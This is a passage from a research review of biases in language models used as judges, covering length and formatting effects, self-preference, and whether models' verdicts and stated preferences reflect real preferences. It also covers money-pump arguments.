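| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers rests on a margin of six pairs and may be due to chance. But it clearly lacks the strong preference for longer answers found in Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork. It warns that rating judges only by their agreement with people can hide such differences.

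Formatting mattered much more than length for Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini judges. The two effects were about equal for Llama 3.3, and both were small for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time.

The most recent evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the judge, the question, the position and the model that wrote it. Because nobody padded the answers artificially, the longer ones may have been more complete, and completeness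 was one of the criteria in the prompt.

Some developers treat all these effects as faults and train them away. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge partly on pairs of judgments meant to make it ignore order, length, formatting and which model wrote each answer. The finished judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% for the model they started with. Without the training stage that used these pairs, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

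### Liking length or believing that longer answers are better

A judge might choose a longer answer because it favours length itself, or because it treats length as a sign that the answer contains more of what the user needs, which can be wrong. Win rates alone don't distinguish these two reasons, but telling the judge that the extra text adds nothing useful should weaken the second more than the first.

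One test would ask the judge whether the extra text adds anything, and then ask which answer is better. A judge that chooses longer answers because it believes the extra text is useful should stop once it recognises that text as filler. If it recognises the filler and still chooses the longer answer, a preference for length itself is the better explanation. Another test would state how long an answer the user wants. A judge that merely assumes users want detail should drop that assumption when told otherwise. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also recommends stating the length, but because many questions leave it undefined.

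The existing experiments only partly show whether judges favour length itself or the information in longer answers. Zheng and colleagues used padded lists that added no information, but didn't check whether Claude-v1 had detected this. Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This proves little for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a judge that simply favoured length would do the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the expanded answers, which suggests that they chose the complete ones for what the extra text contained, although an answer that stops abruptly is easy to reject for other reasons.

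### The first tests of self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that judges and people gave six chatbots. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also rated some other chatbots more highly than people did, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. They said a controlled test is hard because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

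Dubois and colleagues found only small effects of self-preference in a brief comparison of three judges. Claude 3 Opus gave itself a 43.3% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, so it preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own overall. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, well above the 32.7% it got from GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but it also gave the other challengers higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the five chatbots in the same order.

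### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. In one prompt they asked which was better, and in another which the model had written. They averaged the model's probabilities over both orders, which mattered because swapping the summaries reversed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

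GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. For each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 1. If both had applied the same standard, the rates would have added up to 1, because only one summary can win each comparison. Each model therefore preferred its own summaries more often than the other model did, but this doesn't show which of them was wrong.

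Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles, and each model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

This is evidence that recognition causes self-preference. However, the recognition and quality prompts both showed an article with two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so training a model to pick its own summary in reply to the recognition prompt might carry over to the quality prompt. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, fell on the same line, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

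In a simpler experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled as their own. The switch didn't clearly appear on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for summary quality.

### Favouring familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference against human votes. From 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, they took the pairs that included the judge's own answer and had the judge compare the two answers in both orders. They calculated bias as the judge's rate of agreement with people when people preferred the judge's answer, minus its rate of agreement when people preferred the other answer.

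Of eight models tested as judges, GPT-4 had the largest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had chosen its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they hadn't, a difference of 52 percentage points. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also favoured their own answers, while three weaker models slightly underrated theirs.

The figure for GPT-4 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because people chose its answer in 88% of these comparisons. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better 90% of the time and that people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. Half of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with people 98.8% of the time when they voted for GPT-4 and 50% of the time when they voted against it. The difference, 0.488, would be measured as bias even though the judge had none.

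Wataoka and colleagues also proposed an explanation that doesn't require the judge to recognise its own text. A model's perplexity on a text measures how poorly the model predicts it, and is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Models usually have a lower perplexity on their own text, so a judge that favoured predictable text would tend to favour its own.

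Wataoka and colleagues calculated perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, for the six judges where this was possible. Most of the six favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When two answers differed in perplexity by a given amount, most of these judges favoured the predictable one about equally often whether or not they had written it. The researchers concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

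Wataoka and colleagues give an example of GPT-4's bias towards its own answers that suggests a cause besides predictability. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may favour answers that follow the policies it has learned. Favouring an answer for this reason is closer to applying a standard for good answers than to recognising its own writing.

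Later studies also found effects that perplexity doesn't explain. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges compare answers in different languages. Most judges favoured English answers, and perplexity correlated only weakly with their choices, at about −0.3 to −0.4 in the plotted results. The preference for English remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.

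*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own output. Among the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. Recognition may not be the cause, however, since the most recognisable outputs may also be the most typical of the judge's style.

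### Whether the judge's answers are simply better

A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

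On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues call choosing one's own answer when it is correct legitimate self-preference. These percentages overstate how well the models judge, because several of the opponents were weak. A model that had solved 90% of these problems would be right 90% of the time even if it always chose its own answer.

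When Qwen2.5 72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's right one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answer more often. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

A model that gets a problem wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. They counted only the excess of the first rate over the second as self-preference.

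They applied this to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. On average, the judge's difficulty with the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The results for open-ended AlpacaEval instructions, based on data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), show what remained. A majority vote of three other models decided which answer was better.

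| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model had the highest raw rate of choosing its own inferior answers, which makes it seem the most biased, but it was close to guessing. The larger Qwen models made such choices less often, but a larger share of these choices was specific to their own answers. Roytburg and colleagues' correction therefore removes most of the average effect but does not eliminate it in every judge.

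The excess can still include repeated mistakes as well as self-preference. For example, a judge that wrongly calculates the answer to a problem as 42 may vote for its own answer of 42 but not for another model's wrong answer of 17. The subtraction can also hide a judge's preference for its own style if the other model writes similarly, because the judge will then favour inferior answers from both.

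### The same answer ranked by different judges

Ansari and colleagues controlled for quality differently, by comparing the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the seven other judges gave the same answer. They presented the answers anonymously and in random order.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average:

| Judge | Places gained from its own ranking | Average rank from all eight judges | Rivals it ranked below itself |
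|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | 6.52 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 | 18.8% |

The figures in the last column average 65%, whereas they would average 50% if all eight judges had agreed on every ranking. Individual figures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 put itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked it highly. The Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, though not as low as the other judges ranked them.

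The gap was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked the answers without listed criteria. In simulated conversations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Every judge ranked the same answers, so judges can't be favouring themselves only because their answers are better. But the other seven judges might underrate GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results don't show that it overrates itself. The planned review by physicians could help settle this, but it is incomplete.

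The results also don't show that authorship matters. A model's training shapes both how it answers a medical question and how it judges answers, so it may rank its own answer highly because it meets the model's standard, and may rank an identical answer by someone else just as highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a design that could help. Its judges score only other models' answers, including some from their own family, and it records how predictable each text is to each judge.

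### Style or authorship

Two recent experiments with labels seem to contradict each other. In one, Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, and self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. If the judges had favoured answers because they had written them, the labels should have strengthened self-preference. Ansari and colleagues infer that the judges respond to features such as style and formatting.

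Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's strongly affects its score. To remove writing style, they had ten models each select 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then score the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average advantage was 0.003 points after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

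They then labelled selections as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label led to scores 0.43 points higher than the other label, regardless of the selection's true source. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

The labels may explain the difference. Ansari and colleagues gave the names of models, and a judge may not know which name is its own, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge directly whether a selection was its own. They also had it score one selection at a time, while Ansari and colleagues asked for a ranking of eight answers.

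Chae and colleagues take their unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a distinctive pattern of choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns the wording of a text, and here every selection used the same prewritten sentences in shuffled order. The result fits equally well with judges favouring their own style, since no model's selections were written in its own style.

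## Whether a verdict on quality is a preference

A judge that ranks its own style highly may be applying a standard of what helps users or expressing its own taste. The same doubt applies to every verdict, because judging something to be better is not the same as preferring it. For example, a wine judge can give first prize to a sweet wine but drink only dry wine at home.

### Judgments, stated preferences and revealed preferences

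A reply to "Which of these answers is better for the user?" is a judgment, and it can be wrong because the other answer may help the user more. When a model is asked "Which of these outcomes would you prefer?", it states a preference, but the reply has no consequences because the researcher doesn't bring about either outcome. A revealed preference is a choice whose result the chooser must carry out or live with, such as buying a bottle and drinking it. For a language model, the closest equivalent so far is choosing between two tasks and then doing the chosen one.

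Almost all studies of pairwise judges, including those of self-preference, measured judgments of quality rather than preferences. Researchers asked the judge which answer was more helpful or accurate, and often told it to be impartial. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, measured stated preferences by asking models to choose between states of the world.

Other studies are harder to classify. Chawla and colleagues combined questions of fact, such as which city is larger, with questions of taste and morality. Wasson and colleagues asked which of two acts is morally worse. This too is a judgment rather than a preference, since a person can consider disloyalty a minor wrong and still hate being treated disloyally.

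Researchers also disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) treat a model's answer about a specific case as its revealed preference. They first asked models about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then asked about a specific case, such as what an autonomous car should do if it will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. Across 23 principles, the probability of following a principle differed between the two settings by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

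Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the second reply is also hypothetical, because no car actually swerves. Some of the paired questions also differ in substance. In one pair, the first question asks whether people in general put looks above money when choosing a partner, and the second tells the model that it is a man named Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could answer "no" to the first question and pick the better-looking woman for Peter without contradicting itself.

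How well a model's stated principles match its choices in described scenarios also depends on which replies researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and through their choices in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both parts, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. Allowing neutral replies to the abstract questions raised the correlation to about 0.7, because weak comparisons dropped out of the ranking. When neutral replies were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

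### The argument from questions with right answers

Position effects and cycles also appear when the judgment is not a matter of preference. In multiple-choice tests, accuracy depends on the position of the correct option. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the median rate of changed verdicts was even higher than on MT-Bench. Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in judgments about isotope half-lives as well as moral dilemmas.

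Language models presumably have no preference about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. If position bias and intransitive verdicts appear both when a model compares half-lives and when it compares essays, the simplest explanation is that they have the same cause. In that case, these faults in its verdicts on essays would not be evidence about its preferences.

Language models' forecasts have a related problem. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities of future stock returns, measured in standard deviations. One set of replies gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by about 0.033. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make such incoherence ten times as large, much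 as swapping the order of two answers can alter a verdict.

This argument works well against anyone who infers a preference directly from an order flip or a cycle. It is weaker as a general claim, because the same inconsistency can have different causes. Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple orderings to confusion on factual tasks and to plural values on moral ones. They have some evidence of confusion about particular items. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of city populations, 13.8% of trios that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all trios. But they use the same statistical model for both kinds of task and choose between the two explanations mainly by subject matter.

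The argument also doesn't refute the indifference reading. A model that doesn't know which half-life is longer is in much the same situation as one with no preference between two prizes. In both cases, the content gives the model no basis for choosing, so position may determine the choice.

Factual questions allow a test that questions of taste don't. A researcher could ask a model for each half-life separately, then check whether its comparisons flip with the order of the options only when it gets either value wrong. If they also flip when it gets both right, position can override facts the model can state correctly, and it could presumably override a preference too.

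### The same fault in measurements of preference

If a mechanism disturbs every pairwise comparison, it also disturbs the ones researchers use to measure a model's preferences. Anyone who blames a judge's flips on the test must therefore allow for the same fault in the tests that supposedly show stable preferences. This argument limits what researchers can claim about preferences in general, without treating a flip as a preference.

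The moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues show how serious the limit can be. Reversing the order usually changed the results. Physical harm never ranked last under the original order, but it did in four rankings under the reversed order. Wasson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required a model to give at least 90% probability on every pair to the choice implied by a single ranking. Only 8 of the 60 sets passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

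They add that even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that a model weighs moral values. A model that always condemned the act with the longer description would rank the acts consistently without weighing moral values at all.

Position bias isn't always large enough to matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models rarely produced cycles in economic choices, even though they saw each set of options separately. Their estimated risk preferences varied nearly fourfold between model families, so the choices weren't just a default response common to all models. How far position bias limits a claim about preferences therefore depends on its size relative to the preference, which researchers can measure.

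### Twenty models that had to do the task they chose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measured both in choices the models had to carry out. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started the task.

In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 based on what the models wrote when they could write about anything. In a second experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval. In a third, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40 words.

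For the questions and professional tasks, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an added term for position, much like the one Cai and colleagues use for judges. The table gives this term in Elo points for six models, along with each model's chance of picking the first of two equally attractive options. A negative term means a bias toward the second option.

| Model | Bias, questions | Chance of picking the first | Bias, professional tasks | Chance of picking the first |
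|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | 94% | +964 | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | 18% | −639 | 2% |
| Mistral Large | −244 | 20% | +716 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | 16% | +196 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | −62 | 41% | −78 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | 41% | +16 | 52% |

Models still show position bias when they have to do the task they choose. The bias was smaller in models that could reason before choosing, averaging 94 points on questions and 101 on professional tasks, compared with 230 and 417 in models that could not.

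A model's most and least favoured categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart. A bias of 62 points would rarely hide a difference that large, but a bias of 483 points would hide most smaller differences. The reply from measurement error is therefore a serious problem for claims about Llama 3.3 70B and a minor one for claims about GPT-5.4.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues removed the position term from their preference scores. Like DIAL, this correction assumes a constant bias within each experiment. The bias differs between experiments, since the two estimates have opposite signs for 11 of the 20 models, although several estimates are close to zero.

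They did not correct their cycle counts for position bias. More capable models tended to produce cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on a general intelligence index and the logarithm of its cycle rate on the questions. Without the six models that had biases of at least 200 points, the correlation was −0.60, but a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. On professional tasks, there was no clear trend without the seven most biased models (correlation −0.25).

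The researchers consider the full results more representative, because a model's choices are incoherent whether a cycle comes from position or from inconsistent values. That is reasonable for describing how the model behaves, but less so for inferring what it prefers, because a model with fixed preferences can produce all of these cycles.

When three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, noise alone produces a cycle in about one trio in eight. With a position bias of 2, or about 350 Elo points, and a random order for each pair, the share rises to 21%. With no position bias and preferences twice as strong, the share falls to 3%. More capable models in the study had stronger preferences, so larger gaps between scores may explain part of the decline in cycles. That part isn't separate evidence that their underlying preferences are more transitive.

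The preferences were often similar across models. Almost all models favoured the questions based on their own free writing, and all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. But choosing a question may still involve a judgment, because a model asked which question it would prefer to answer could pick the one it can help with most. Consistent with this, questions that allowed a very helpful answer gained about 204 points over those that didn't.

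A model's choice between a short and a long version of a task is better evidence of something other than a judgment about quality. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. If the models chose only according to what served the user, the tedium of the task should make little difference.

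It remains unclear what a model stands to gain or lose by its choice. A person who chooses the longer list gives up time, whereas a model produces more text. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues avoid this issue by defining a preference as a disposition to choose, and they found preferences in that sense. They take no position on whether models have experiences. If a preference must also motivate behaviour elsewhere, a different test is needed.

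### Preferred outcomes that did not work as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran such a test on seven models. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' procedure to rank outcomes for each model. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

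Many of these choices were easy, because saving 1,000 people is clearly better than saving one. But the rankings also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which had no such numbers to compare.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the same model wrote two texts, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

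If the preferences had motivated the models, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have been better. Those texts won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Text expected to win | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
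| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after a strong appeal for effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Written with no outcome attached | Written for a harmful outcome | 59.5% |

The appeal for effort helped in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better texts than they usually did, and the judges could detect a difference. Some of that difference may be length, since the appeal made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to choose longer texts. But translations also became more fluent, which a preference for length doesn't explain.

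Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the promised outcomes were too weak. Larger gaps between a model's two outcomes didn't reliably increase the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, and the confidence interval doesn't rule out a small effect, but any effect would be far smaller than the effect of asking for effort.

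The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a blog post about the study, one of the researchers thought it reasonable to worry that models might recognise a test, but doubted that this explained the result. The harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the writing in the same fictional competition, even after the researchers had removed refusals. This gives the doubt some support, because the models evidently didn't ignore every promise.

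The models' stated preferences may be judgments. A model asked whether it would prefer to save 1,000 people or one may report which outcome is better by ordinary moral standards. That report can be consistent without giving the model any reason to write a better essay. Or the models may prefer some outcomes but have learned to put the same effort into every task unless the user asks for more. Many people work this way. A good translator, for example, doesn't translate worse for a client whose cause they dislike. The experiment shows that these preferences don't act as incentives for writing, but it can't show that they aren't preferences.

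Stated preferences sometimes predict other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that five leading models had consistent preferences, which matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Advice is closer to a stated preference than effort is, since giving advice and stating a preference both involve recommending one thing over another.

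### Whether a cyclic judge can lose anything

Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard money-pump argument against cyclic preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. It should be willing to trade A for C, and then C for B. A trader now offers to return A in exchange for B and a small fee. Since the agent prefers A to B, it pays. It now owns A again but has less money.

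According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, such arguments are meant to show that someone who breaks a rule of rationality can face a series of choices that guarantees a loss, even if the person exploiting them knows nothing that they don't.

Cyclic verdicts don't obviously expose a pairwise judge to a money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays a fee for each trade and ends up with what it started with. A judge that picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A gives each verdict in reply to a separate prompt, usually without seeing the earlier ones. It owns none of the answers, and picking A over B doesn't trade one for the other. It also never compares B with A minus a fee, so its verdicts don't show that it would pay anything to get A.

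Andrews and Sarkar similarly use imaginary trades to measure how incoherent forecasts are. In their example, someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and a third of a unit against the wide one, at the model's own odds, would make a profit of about 0.011 units whatever the stock did. But the model gave each forecast in a separate session and no one placed any bets, so the profit is only a measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

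An agent would lose something through a cycle only if it kept a possession from one comparison to the next and exchanged it whenever a verdict favoured the alternative. Each exchange would also have to use up something of value, the offers would have to follow the cycle, and the agent would have to keep accepting them after returning to its starting point.

A writing agent could meet these conditions. Suppose it keeps one current draft, asks a judge to compare it with an alternative, and adopts the winner. Each comparison costs 2 cents. If the judge's verdicts are cyclic, the agent may replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. Each round costs 6 cents and ends with the original draft, so 1,000 rounds would waste $60. Whoever pays for the comparisons loses that money, and the loss matters to the agent only if it has some use for the money.

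Position bias could cause the same problem with only two drafts. If the prompt always shows the current draft first and the judge always picks the second, the agent will replace draft A with draft B and then B with A for as long as the program runs. Requiring a new draft to win in both orders would stop this, but it wouldn't stop a cycle of three in which each draft beats the next in both orders. A rule against returning to a rejected draft would stop both.

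Philosophers have proposed similar defences for rational agents, such as looking ahead to the final trade or sticking to a plan. Gustafsson replies that other money pumps work even against agents that look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems. These replies bear on whether cyclic preferences are rational, which an engineer who only wants to stop the waste doesn't need to settle.

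The risk is more direct for models that trade. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chadwick and colleagues that money pumps could exploit language models' intransitive orderings. But even a successful money pump wouldn't prove that a model has preferences. A program with the fixed rules "swap A for C", "swap C for B" and "pay a cent to swap B for A" would lose money in the same way.
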